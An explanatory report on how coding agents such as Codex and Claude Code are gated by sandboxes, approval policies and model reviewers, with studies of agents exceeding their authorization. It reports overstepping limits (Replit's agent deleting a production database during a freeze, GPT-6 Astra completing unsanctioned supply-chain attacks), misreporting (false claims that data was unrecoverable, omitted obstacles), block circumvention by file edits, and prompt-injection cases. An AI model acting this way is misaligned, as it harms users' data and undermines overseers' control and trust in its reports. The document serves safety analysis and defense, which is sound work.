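Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* why they gave this decision to a separate agent. The main agent's training rewards it for completing the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval request as an obstacle. The reviewer has only this decision to make. In their snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person in manual mode. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer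 way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

OpenAI gives its reviewer more information than Anthropic gives its classifier. OpenAI's reviewer receives a condensed transcript that includes the agent's visible messages and relevant tool output, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can run read-only checks. It can therefore find out where a job number came from, which Anthropic's classifier can't. But it is also exposed to the agent's arguments and to any text planted in the tool output. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. In Anthropic's own test, its classifier did worse with the extra material, which is a reason to leave it out. But that test used a set of overeager actions and a different reviewer, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer would do better with less.

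The reviewer never examines what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues add that the reviewer isn't a defense against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a dangerous request look ordinary or cause harm inside the sandbox without requesting to act outside it.

Michael and Roesner's survey faulted commercial agents for offering a choice between constant prompts and model reviewers with "little transparency or user control". That seems partly unfair to Codex and Claude Code. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy, Claude Code can print its classifier's rules, and users can change both. Individual decisions are harder to inspect. In most sessions, Claude Code explains a block only by naming the rule its classifier matched. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists new documentation in November for Codex's "prompt-user" command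 rules, which require fresh approval from a human.

### After repeated refusals

When a model reviewer refuses an action, both products normally return the refusal to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. Codex also instructs the agent to stop and ask the user if there is no safer approach. This makes wrong refusals tolerable, because the agent can retry and the session continues. But an agent that keeps asking might eventually get a wrong approval, so both products limit the number of refusals.

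Claude Code pauses auto mode after three blocks in a row or 20 in total and goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. Users can't change either limit. Codex counts denials within a single turn, which is the work it does on one user message. It aborts the turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews.

The two sets of limits respond to different patterns of denials. If a reviewer refuses every tenth request, any 50 reviews include about five denials, so Codex would continue indefinitely. Claude Code would reach its limit of 20 total denials after about 200 reviewed actions and involve the user again.

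### When no answer comes

Both products refuse the action when the gate gets no usable answer, for example because the reviewing model times out, it returns something the harness can't read, or the connection drops partway through. OpenAI applies this to failures in preparing the review, running it and reading its result. When a review times out, Codex also tells the agent that the timeout doesn't show the action is unsafe, so the agent has no reason to treat the action as forbidden.

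Claude Code blocks an action if it can't interpret the classifier's reply, or if a separate safety system rejects the classifier's request. In many sessions the review now happens on Anthropic's servers, as part of the ordinary requests to the model. If the servers return no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, and after ten responses in a row without a verdict it can end the turn. The approval gate is stricter in this respect than the sandbox, because by default Claude Code runs commands unprotected when the sandbox can't start.

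An absent approver is a more common problem than a broken model. Crosley points out that the interactive version of Codex under `on-request` waits at the first approval if nobody is at the keyboard. The unattended job does no harm, but it doesn't finish. OpenAI therefore recommends `never` for such jobs.

When nobody is available to approve a call, Claude Code's response depends on whether the session is interactive. Non-interactive runs, which developers use in scripts, now start in Manual mode by default, and Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or program approves it. In an interactive session, an ordinary prompt waits for the user. However, in `auto` and `bypassPermissions` modes, a command that would delete something like the home folder triggers a two-minute countdown in the terminal. If nobody responds, Claude Code denies the command and lets the agent continue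 with other work. After three unanswered countdowns, it stops asking and denies such commands immediately.

Anthropic has loosened one of these safeguards. When it first described auto mode, it said that a non-interactive run would end after too many blocks, since there was no user to ask. According to its current documentation, Claude Code refuses the action but lets the run continue. A few mistaken blocks therefore no longer end a long job. But an agent attempting something the user wouldn't want can now keep trying, and no user is there to notice if the classifier mistakenly allows a later attempt.

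### Auto mode becomes the default

Users originally had to turn on auto mode themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026), Anthropic announced that new sessions on its plans for individuals and smaller teams (Pro, Max and Team) would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in, so that their administrators could review the change first. Anthropic justified the switch with tests in which auto mode stopped more dangerous commands than people did.

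Anthropic wrote in an update dated 22 October that auto mode would also become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. Anthropic now documents auto mode as the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in Claude Code on every plan and provider, starting with version 2.1.283. Older versions keep the narrower default.

Organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health data law, start in Manual mode instead, as do non-interactive runs from version 2.1.302. Users who had already chosen another mode keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether they want to switch. Administrators can turn auto mode off. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

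OpenAI has been more cautious with the equivalent setting. According to its Codex documentation, approval requests go to the user unless somebody turns on Auto-review.

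## How sandbox limits and approval rules work together

The sandbox setting and the approval policy together determine what happens to a tool call, so a developer has to check both to predict what an agent can do.

### Five actions under four combinations

The table shows how four combinations of Codex settings handle the five actions an agent might propose while fixing a failing test. The results assume that the developer has added no command rules, the sandbox blocks the network unless it is set to full access, and the production database is on another machine. A "C" marks results that also depend on credentials, meaning that the action, once it runs, succeeds only if the agent has a login with sufficient rights on the remote service.

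| Action | Read-only, never ask | Workspace-write, on-request | Full access, ask for untrusted commands | Full access, never ask |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Read the repository | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit a source file | Fails | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Download a package | Fails | Asks | Asks | Runs |
| Push to main | Fails | Asks (C) | Asks (C) | Runs (C) |
| Delete production rows | Fails | Asks (C) | Asks (C) | Runs (C) |

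Credentials don't matter in the read-only column, because the push and the deletion never reach the remote service.

The "untrusted" column describes a policy that OpenAI retired in August 2026. Its entries are partly inferred from the policy's rule that Codex ask before running any command that was not a known-safe read, because OpenAI's list of common combinations paired the policy only with workspace-write. Codex could edit files without asking, but an edit made through a shell command would probably have needed approval.

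The two middle columns match, but for different reasons. In workspace-write, Codex asks about the download because the sandbox blocks the network. With full access, it asked because the download command was not a known-safe read. In workspace-write with `on-request`, Codex therefore runs the project's tests without asking, while under `untrusted` it would normally have asked first.

"Full access" gives the agent access only to what its environment contains, which may be very little. If the Linux sandbox can't run inside a container, OpenAI suggests configuring the container to provide the isolation and giving Codex full access within it. In a container with no credentials and no network apart from the model connection, the last three actions would fail even under "full access, never ask". But OpenAI warns that when Codex has full access, a malicious project can extract anything available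 in the container, including Codex's own credentials, and recommends this setup only for trusted repositories.

Full access also changes web search, which the table leaves out. Codex normally answers searches from a cache that OpenAI maintains, but with full access it fetches live results by default. The agent then reads more material that strangers can alter while it has the most freedom to act on it.

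Codex recommends workspace-write with `on-request` for folders under version control. It recommends read-only for other folders, probably because the developer couldn't easily undo a bad edit.

### Widening the sandbox removes approval requests

Users can set the sandbox and the approval policy separately, but the two are not independent under `on-request`, because most approval requests occur when an action would exceed the sandbox's limits.

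Suppose the developer gets tired of approving package downloads and adds `network_access = true` to the Codex configuration. Codex can now download packages, push to main and delete production rows without asking, because it had been asking about these actions only when they needed the network. The approval policy is still `on-request`, and the developer may well believe that it still covers the push. Only the agent's credentials now limit what it can do to the database.

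The effect of widening the sandbox depends on the approval policy. Under `never`, turning on the network allows three actions that would otherwise fail. Under `on-request`, the same three actions run without first asking a person for approval, and this change is easier to miss because nothing was visibly broken before.

Under the retired `untrusted` policy, the command itself triggered the approval prompt, regardless of where the sandbox boundary lay. A prompt rule for `git push` works the same way, so the prompt still appears after network access is turned on. Codex also requires approval for connected tools that advertise a destructive action, wherever the boundary lies, as long as the tool is labeled correctly.

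If the agent only needs to reach the package registry, a developer can widen the sandbox less by turning on both the network and the Codex proxy and allowing only that host. The proxy would then block a push to a code-hosting site, and a blocked network request can go to a reviewer. The settings are easy to get wrong because, according to OpenAI, the proxy does nothing while the network is off, and the network is unrestricted while the proxy is off, as it is by default.

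`on-request` is meant to reduce the number of questions inside the boundary, so none of this is a design mistake. However, a setting labeled as network access also controls approvals, which users can't tell from its name. An organization that turns on Codex's optional telemetry can at least see the change, because the log records whether the configuration or the user decided each tool call.

### When one of the controls fails

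A sandbox can block actions that the approval gate misses, such as a test script's attempt to change the developer's startup file.

A sandbox offers little protection against a wrong approval, because its limits don't apply to a command that the reviewer has allowed to run outside it. If the reviewer approves a deletion after mistaking the production database for a test copy, only a login without permission to delete can still prevent the data loss.

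Human approval can make up for a missing sandbox only as far as the reviewer understands what a command will do. With full access and the `untrusted` approval policy, Codex would have asked about the push and the deletion, and an attentive developer could have refused both. But the developer would also have had to approve the test run, and every script in it would then have had the developer's full permissions.

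Under `on-request`, the sandbox and the approval step can fail together. If a flaw lets a command past the sandbox without any access being blocked, nothing triggers an approval request. TecnoAndroid's report of two Codex flaws that let commands run outside the sandbox without approval is consistent with this. A developer therefore has reason to control the push and the deletion with a protection that does not depend on the sandbox, such as a command rule or a restricted credential.

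### Technical access is not authorization

In `workspace-write`, an agent can delete every source file in the project without asking for approval, even though a developer who asked it to fix a test has not authorized that. The `on-request` setting treats every action inside the sandbox as permitted, which is reasonable for ordinary edits but not for mass deletion.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent on Replit, an online platform for building software. By his public account, the agent deleted the production database even though he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent also wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate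 development databases from production databases.

The freeze withdrew the agent's authorization but did not change its technical access, because Lemkin gave it as an instruction and no control outside the model enforced it. Separating the databases removes the agent's access to production data, so an agent that ignores or misreads a freeze cannot delete that data.

### How often agents exceed their authorization

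Lemkin's case doesn't show how often agents exceed their authorization. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark that measures how often agents stay within their authorization when nothing forces them to.

They started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its user's request. For each case, they wrote a contract that lists the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions the instruction does not cover. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and allows it to consult a forum, but does not authorize it to post there. The agent published sensitive code in a forum reply and then gave the user the correct fix. A benchmark that scores only task completion would count this run as a success.

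The researchers expanded the cases to 286 tasks in ten domains, from software development to healthcare, by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. The agent could technically take the unauthorized action, but it could also reach the goal by an authorized route. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused any unauthorized proposal, but never volunteered where the limits were.

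The study tested four models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. Each model ran every task at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses (OpenHands, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK), for 6,864 runs in total.

The agents took at least one of the listed unauthorized actions in 19.2% of the runs. The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's harness, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same harness. The rate for a given model also varied somewhat by harness. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 13.5% in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

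Competence did little to prevent unauthorized actions. They occurred in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task, and GLM 5.3 had the worst rates despite completing about 95% of its tasks. More reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

Zhang and colleagues also compared matched versions of the same task. In 87 pairs, one version contained a malicious injection and the other contained everyday work pressure. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with an injection and 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressure, so a defense that only looks for planted instructions would miss a large share of these failures. In another 91 pairs, the unauthorized action did direct harm in only one version. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs of that version and 20.8% of runs of the other. This difference could be due to chance, so there is little sign that agents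 hold back when the action would do direct harm.

Agents consulted the user before finishing in fewer than a third of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest, and the association remained after adjustment for model, harness, effort and domain. This does not prove that asking prevents overstepping, because the agents chose when to ask and may have asked mostly in tasks where the limit was easy to notice.

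Zhang and colleagues' claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to exceed the authorization seems too strong. Every task was derived from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and every task puts some pressure on the agent, so the rate in ordinary work could be much lower. But the benchmark may also undercount violations, because it scores only actions listed beforehand. Each task had a five-minute limit, and the main results come from one run of each task per configuration. The judge was another model, Claude Opus 5.5, though a human annotator who labeled 100 runs without seeing its verdicts agreed with 97% of its authorization labels.

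The standard Codex preset would stop some of these actions and allow others. A shell command that posts to a forum needs network access, so Codex would ask for approval first. Codex would allow a deletion inside the workspace without asking, so whether it happens depends on the model.

### A model withheld over scope

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

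Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a tension between persistence and staying in scope behind the decision. The model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is finished, but Jain said it was hard to balance persistence with staying in scope. In the case of the failing test, an agent that gives up as soon as the sandbox blocks a download is not much use, but one that keeps looking for another way to get the package may find one that the developer would have forbidden.

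The press reports give no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra and don't describe the tests, so people outside OpenAI can't tell how far short it fell. The record of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, suggests that the size of the shortfall would depend on the tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for more severe kinds of misaligned behavior.

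The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite order in simulated cybersecurity tasks, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. In some runs, the model concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

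These findings are compatible, since fixing code and attacking simulated networks are very different tasks. But a developer can't take a good score on coding tasks as evidence of restraint elsewhere.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model is similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. That would put OpenAI roughly back at the earlier model's level. The omissions also matter for approvals, because a user who doesn't hear about an obstacle has no reason to ask how the agent got around it.

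### The confused deputy

An agent can also misuse its access on behalf of somebody else. In 1988 the computer scientist Norm Hardy described a program in this position and called it a confused deputy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells his example. A compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write usage statistics in a system folder that also held a file called BILL. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. When one user chose BILL, the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it used its own permission to carry out the user's request.

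*Proof-of-Continuity* turns the example into a definition. Let *(o, r)* be a right *r* over an object *o*, such as writing to the billing file. A confused deputy occurs when:

1. the user does not have *(o, r)*;
2. the deputy does have it;
3. the user sends the deputy a request;
4. the deputy exercises *(o, r)* as a consequence of that request.

A sandbox around the compiler might not have helped, because the compiler needed to write in that folder, and a rule that allowed writes to the whole folder would have allowed this write too.

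An agent can use its own access to do something that the person instructing it has no right to do. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks a company's agent to show everybody's salary. The employee can't open the personnel database, but the agent can because it also does administrative work, so it answers the question.

A request may also come from someone who isn't a user of the system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without passing on the job's read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can check the caller's identity, but it can't detect that a stranger's email triggered the call.

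The agent fixing the test would also be a confused deputy if it obeyed an instruction planted in a downloaded package. It would be using the developer's database password to delete rows for a stranger who has no right to delete them.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines three widely available kits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none of them checks each call's actual values against a policy before it runs. If the agent has a tool for changing the account that receives a merchant's payouts, the kit confirms that the tool exists and that the account number has the right format, but leaves the model to determine whether the money should go to that account.

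The audit covers defaults in public code, and developers can add such a check or a human approval step to the kits. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a mock payment system. He submitted one fixed call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain's normal path executed it. ScopeGate, a checker he wrote, blocked the same call.

ScopeGate, which contains no model, refuses any tool that the operator has not listed, any restricted value (such as an account number) that is not on the operator's list, any amount over a ceiling, and any side-effecting call that lacks a required key for preventing duplicates. The operator has to write these lists without using the model's output, since text that can cause the model to make a bad call could otherwise also cause it to approve one.

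In tests by its own developer, ScopeGate denied all 29 unauthorized attempts by a model that saw the reason for each refusal and adjusted its next attempt. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. Because the developer was testing his own tool with mock payments, the results are better evidence that the check is feasible than that it would work reliably in practice. The approach also suits payments better than coding, because a merchant can list its payout accounts in advance, but a programmer can't easily list every file a bug fix will need to change.

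### Narrowing the credential

A remote service can enforce a similar limit through the credential. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tests how effective this is by separating what the model tries to do from what the service allows.

To compare four authorization schemes, Hagverdiyev let the model read material containing a planted instruction, recorded the single request it made next, and submitted that same request under each scheme. He reset the service to the same state each time. If he had run the agent separately with each credential, it might have attempted a deletion in one run and a harmless read in another simply because a model's output varies.

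One scheme used a broad credential that was valid for the task but didn't limit actions or resources. The others restricted the agent to the actions and resources the task needed. Two of these also required either proof that the sender was the credential's rightful holder or a check by an outside policy program.

Five small models, with three to eight billion parameters, each ran 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments ten times. After reading the planted material, the models made 2,054 requests that the task did not authorize. The service executed 1,649 of these with the broad credential and none with the restricted ones. With the restricted credentials, it also refused no legitimate tool requests at that step. Under the broad credential, the share of decisions that ended in harm ranged from 8.9% for Qwen3 4B to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

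The zero is weak evidence because the researcher wrote the correct limits for every task by hand and chose attacks that fell outside them, so any working check would have refused them. The two additional protections did not reduce harm further because the basic limits had already stopped all of it. The study also cannot show whether a restricted credential makes a model harder to mislead, because Hagverdiyev recorded each request once and reused it under every scheme. It measures only what the service carried out. After a refusal under the basic restricted credential, Mistral 7B found a safe way to continue only about 54% of the time, while Qwen3 4B always did.

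Hagverdiyev repeated the comparison with six tasks from AgentDojo, an established benchmark for prompt injection. The attack succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with the broad credential and in none of 24 with the restricted one. The agents completed the user's task in only five runs with the broad credential and six with the restricted one, so these results provide little evidence about whether restricted credentials get in the way of useful work. The models are also far weaker than the ones developers would choose for coding, which probably affects how often they follow injected instructions but should not affect whether a service refuses a request outside the credential's limits.

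Restricted credentials can't stop an agent from misusing an action it is allowed to take. *DelegateGuard* (2026) examines systems in which an agent that passes work to another can narrow the authority it hands over but never add to it. This rule limits several kinds of abuse, including sending data to destinations outside the grant. But the paper proves that a monitor that ignores the content and amount of data being sent can't prevent a leak through a channel that is authorized and visible to outsiders. For example, if the developer has allowed the agent to comment on a public bug report, a credential limited to posting those comments will also let it post a password there. Catching the password requires checking the content of the comment.

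## Matching permission tiers to the risk of an action

An agent that may comment on a public bug report can post a useful comment or a password. A permission that treats every use of the tool alike will be too loose for the password or too strict for the useful comment. Agent developers therefore try to sort actions into permission tiers, with all actions in a tier handled the same way. The harness can run an action directly, run it in a sandbox, ask a reviewer or refuse. The right tier depends on how much harm the action could do and how likely it is that the user doesn't want it.

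### What makes an action risky

Five properties matter most:

- Reversibility: whether somebody can undo the action, and at what cost. Git can restore a source file from the last commit, but deleted database rows come back only if there is a recent backup.
- Blast radius: how widely the harm spreads. An edit in the developer's own folder affects one person at first, while a push to main affects everyone who builds on that branch.
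- Reach: whether the effects leave the user's environment. Once a file is on somebody else's server, deleting the local copy doesn't bring it back.
- Sensitivity of the data: reading customer records changes nothing on the disk, but it puts them in the prompt, and a later tool call could send them elsewhere.
- Clarity of the request: whether the user asked for this action, asked for something that might include it, or never mentioned it.

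Unlike the other factors, clarity affects the chance that an action is unwanted, not the harm it would do. Anthropic scored these separately in a study of real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for severity, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Deleting production rows is just as severe when the developer has ordered it, but then the agent has not exceeded its authorization.

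An action's properties also depend on the circumstances. An edit is easy to undo in a folder under version control but may be permanent in one that isn't.

### The five actions in tiers

For an agent that a developer has told to fix a failing test, the five actions might fall into these tiers:

| Action | Main considerations | Tier |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Read the repository | Changes nothing, and the task requires it | Run |
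| Edit a source file | Easy to undo, confined to one folder, clearly part of the request | Run inside the sandbox |
| Download a package | Brings in somebody else's code, and the request may not cover it | Ask, unless the project already declares the package |
| Push to main | Affects colleagues, and is awkward to withdraw once they have built on it | Ask |
| Delete production rows | Possibly permanent, affects live records, not part of the request | Refuse |

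These placements are judgments about one request. If the developer had asked the agent to delete the test accounts from the production database, refusing would make the agent useless for the job. Asking for approval would be more sensible, because the reviewer could check the rows the command would delete against the ones the developer named. Reading the repository would need more care if it contained passwords.

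A refusal doesn't have to prevent the work either. The developer can still run the deletion personally, from an ordinary terminal.

### When a question is worth its cost

A simple calculation separates the actions worth asking about from the ones that should just run. Let *p* be the chance that an action is unwanted and *L* the loss if an unwanted action goes ahead. Without a question, the expected loss is *p × L*. If the harness asks, the reviewer catches a share *d* of the unwanted actions, so the expected loss falls to *p × (1 − d) × L*, but the interruption costs *c*. Asking is worthwhile when the loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the interruption:

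*p × L × d > c*

In an invented example, one action in a thousand is unwanted (*p* = 0.001), an unwanted action costs $10,000, and an interruption costs $0.50, or about half a minute of a developer's time. If the reviewer catches 17% of unwanted actions, asking for approval prevents an expected loss of $1.70 for $0.50. If the reviewer catches only 5%, asking prevents an expected loss of $0.50 and breaks even.

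The two values of *d* are less arbitrary than the other figures. In an experiment by Anthropic, paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This suggests that each question not only interrupts the reviewer but may also make them less attentive to the next one. A question whose benefit barely outweighs the interruption is therefore probably not worth asking.

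A sandbox can replace a request for approval because it lowers *L*. Suppose a sandbox limits the worst outcome of the same action to $100, the cost of redoing some lost edits. This cuts the expected loss from $10 to $0.10, while a reviewer who catches 17% of unwanted actions would cut it only to $8.30. With the sandbox in place, asking the reviewer would prevent less than two cents of expected loss, so the harness should run the action without asking. A credential without delete permission lowers *L* in the same way.

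When too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI similarly advises Codex users to fix the boundary first, for instance by adding one scratch folder that the agent may write to, rather than teach the reviewer to approve routine requests.

Using a model as the reviewer lowers *c*. If a review costs one cent and catches half of the unwanted actions (again invented figures), it is worth running even on the sandboxed action, where it prevents five cents of expected loss. This is one reason to have a model review actions that would not justify interrupting a person.

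The harness should refuse actions that could cause extreme losses, because asking for approval leaves too much of the risk in place. If the possible loss is $10 million and the other original figures stay the same, asking prevents an expected loss of $1,700, which easily justifies the interruption. But the reviewer still misses 83% of unwanted actions, so an expected loss of $8,300 remains each time the agent proposes such an action. If the action is worth $100 to the user when it is wanted, the remaining expected loss far exceeds the benefit.

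The rule is better for comparing actions than for calculating an exact threshold, because developers rarely know *p* and the harm from something like a leak of medical records is hard to quantify. A reviewer may also refuse something the user wanted, and *c* should include the harm from that mistake.

### Auto mode's tiers and block rules

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, mostly according to the tool the agent uses. In Anthropic's first description, tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run immediately, as do actions covered by the user's narrow allow rules. Edits inside the project folder also run without review, because Anthropic reasoned that developers can inspect them through version control. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations elsewhere on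 the machine.

The classifier starts with more than twenty block rules in four groups:

- Destroy or exfiltrate: cause irreversible loss or send internal data outside, for instance by deleting cloud storage in bulk.
- Degrade security posture: make a system harder to monitor or defend, for instance by turning off its logs.
- Cross trust boundaries: act on something the agent has no basis to trust, such as code cloned from an outside repository.
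- Bypass review or affect others: skip safeguards on shared systems, or change jobs and resources the agent did not create.

Most of these correspond to the properties above, but the security rules cover actions that may do no direct harm. For example, turning off a log causes no immediate loss, but it makes later damage harder to notice and so raises the expected loss from every later action.

Three cases that Anthropic adapted from its incident log show how the rules apply to an agent trying to be helpful. One agent met an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Auto mode would block the search because those tokens might belong to a different task. Another agent prepared to post a script on a public code-sharing service for debugging, although the user might have considered the script confidential. After a deployment failed a preliminary check,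 a third agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

Auto mode now divides its block rules into soft and hard denials. According to Anthropic, soft denials cover destructive actions that the user can authorize, such as force-pushes (which overwrite a branch's history) and production deployments. The classifier allows one of these actions if it matches a listed exception or if the user's message specifically describes it. For example, a user can authorize a force-push by writing "force-push this branch", but a general request like "clean up the repo" is not enough.

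Hard denials apply without exception, even when the user requests the action. The only built-in one covers data exfiltration, which fits the argument for refusing actions that risk extreme losses, since nobody can recall data after it has left. Users and organizations can add others. A developer who wants the agent never to delete production rows has to add a rule, because the built-in denial doesn't cover that.

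Even a hard denial applies only in auto mode, so the user can switch to another mode or run the command personally. An organization that wants to block an action in every mode needs an ordinary deny rule in its centrally managed settings. Soft denials give organizations even less control, because an exception in a developer's own settings can override an organization's soft rule.

If a user customizes one of the lists and leaves out the entry that stands for the defaults, Claude Code discards the built-in rules of that kind. A developer who adds a single hard denial this way would lose the rule against exfiltration.

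Auto mode's decisions depend heavily on what the user says. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defenses for agents, used instructions in the system prompt to make Claude Code propose particular tool calls, and auto mode denied some of them. When the same instructions were in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call presented to it. This is partly what Anthropic intends, because a user who describes an exact action has authorized it. But auto mode therefore offers little protection when a user asks for something harmful by mistake.

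### Auto-review's risk ratings

OpenAI's Auto-review, the model reviewer in Codex, rates the risk of each request and combines the rating with how clearly the user authorized the action. OpenAI describes four levels:

| Risk | Treatment |
| :- | :- |
| Low or medium | Can proceed if the policy allows it |
| High | Needs enough authorization from the user, and no deny rule may match |
| Critical | Denied |

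The policy screens for data exfiltration, credential searches, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions. User authorization matters most at the high level, where the loss would be serious. The decision there depends on how likely the action is to be unwanted, and a clear request makes that unlikely. Trębacz and colleagues confirm that the reviewer approves nominally risky actions the user explicitly requested. At the critical level, a clear request is not enough for approval.

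This resembles auto mode's division into soft and hard denials. But auto mode's built-in hard denial applies to one kind of action, sending data to outsiders, whereas Auto-review's applies to any action that would cause enough harm. Rating actions by their harm can cover dangers that nobody listed in advance, but it depends on the reviewer's estimate. If the reviewer mistakes the production database for a test copy, it may rate the deletion as medium.

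OpenAI lets users select a denied action for another attempt, but the request goes through Auto-review again. The reviewer sees that the user has approved the action but can still deny it if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

Actions that run inside the Codex sandbox never receive a rating. Organizations can also use command rules to decide many of the others in advance. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists some of the rules that OpenAI applies to its own staff. One lets Codex view and list pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) without approval. Another lets it run the `get`, `describe` and `logs` subcommands of `kubectl`, a program that controls clusters of servers, without approval. These three subcommands only retrieve information, but `kubectl` can also shut down a service, so a rule that allowed all of `kubectl` would put shutting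 down a service in the same tier as checking its status.

### Labels that tools carry

Commands such as `kubectl get` are well known enough that people can write rules for them. Tools from MCP servers vary more, and the harness often has only the descriptions and labels their developers supply. OpenAI's Codex requires approval for tools labeled destructive, even if they are also labeled read-only.

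Claude Code supports a stricter label. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, no mode, not even `bypassPermissions`, automatically approves an MCP tool marked as requiring user interaction. But in Codex, a model can give the required approval, because Auto-review also handles requests triggered by a tool's label.

It is safer to rely on a tool's label to add an approval prompt than to skip one. If a developer wrongly marks a harmless tool as destructive, the user is interrupted a few times, but if a developer wrongly marks a destructive tool as read-only, the user could lose a database. A malicious developer would have a strong reason to mislabel a destructive tool this way.

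Labels are also crude because they describe a tool, not a particular call. A tool that runs any database query can delete records, so its developer should mark it as destructive. The agent then needs approval even to count the rows in a table. Splitting the tool into one that reads data and one that changes it would let each have an accurate label.

### A stress test of auto mode

Tiers based on the tool can also put a harmful action in a tier that nobody reviews. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode with 128 scenarios in which the user's aim was clear but the exact scope often was not. The agent had to delete old Git branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clean up stored files. In one, the user asked it to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", but jobs belonging to other people or tickets had similar names.

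The researchers varied how explicit the request was, how many targets it could cover, and whether the agent was working in a low-impact environment or a high-impact one, such as a production queue. A fixed rule used the ticket, the owner and the environment to determine which targets the request authorized. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran in isolated containers with substitutes for the real command-line tools.

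It attempted 253 actions that would change something, and a model judged each one against the list of authorized targets:

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
| :- | :- | :- |
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 reviewed by the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped review | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

The file edits made up 36.8% of all changes. Auto mode allowed them without review because they were in the project folder. In this test, that folder also held files recording the state of jobs, services and stored objects. When the agent could not find the usual command for cancelling a job, it often edited the record instead. In one example, the classifier blocked a command to cancel a job the user had not authorized, but removing the same job from the records with the file-editing tool needed no approval. Ji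 and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate evasion, since the agent was using whatever tool was available.

The gap had its largest effect when the agent was cleaning up stored files. Auto mode allowed 78 of 84 unsafe actions in those scenarios, and 49 of the 78 were file edits.

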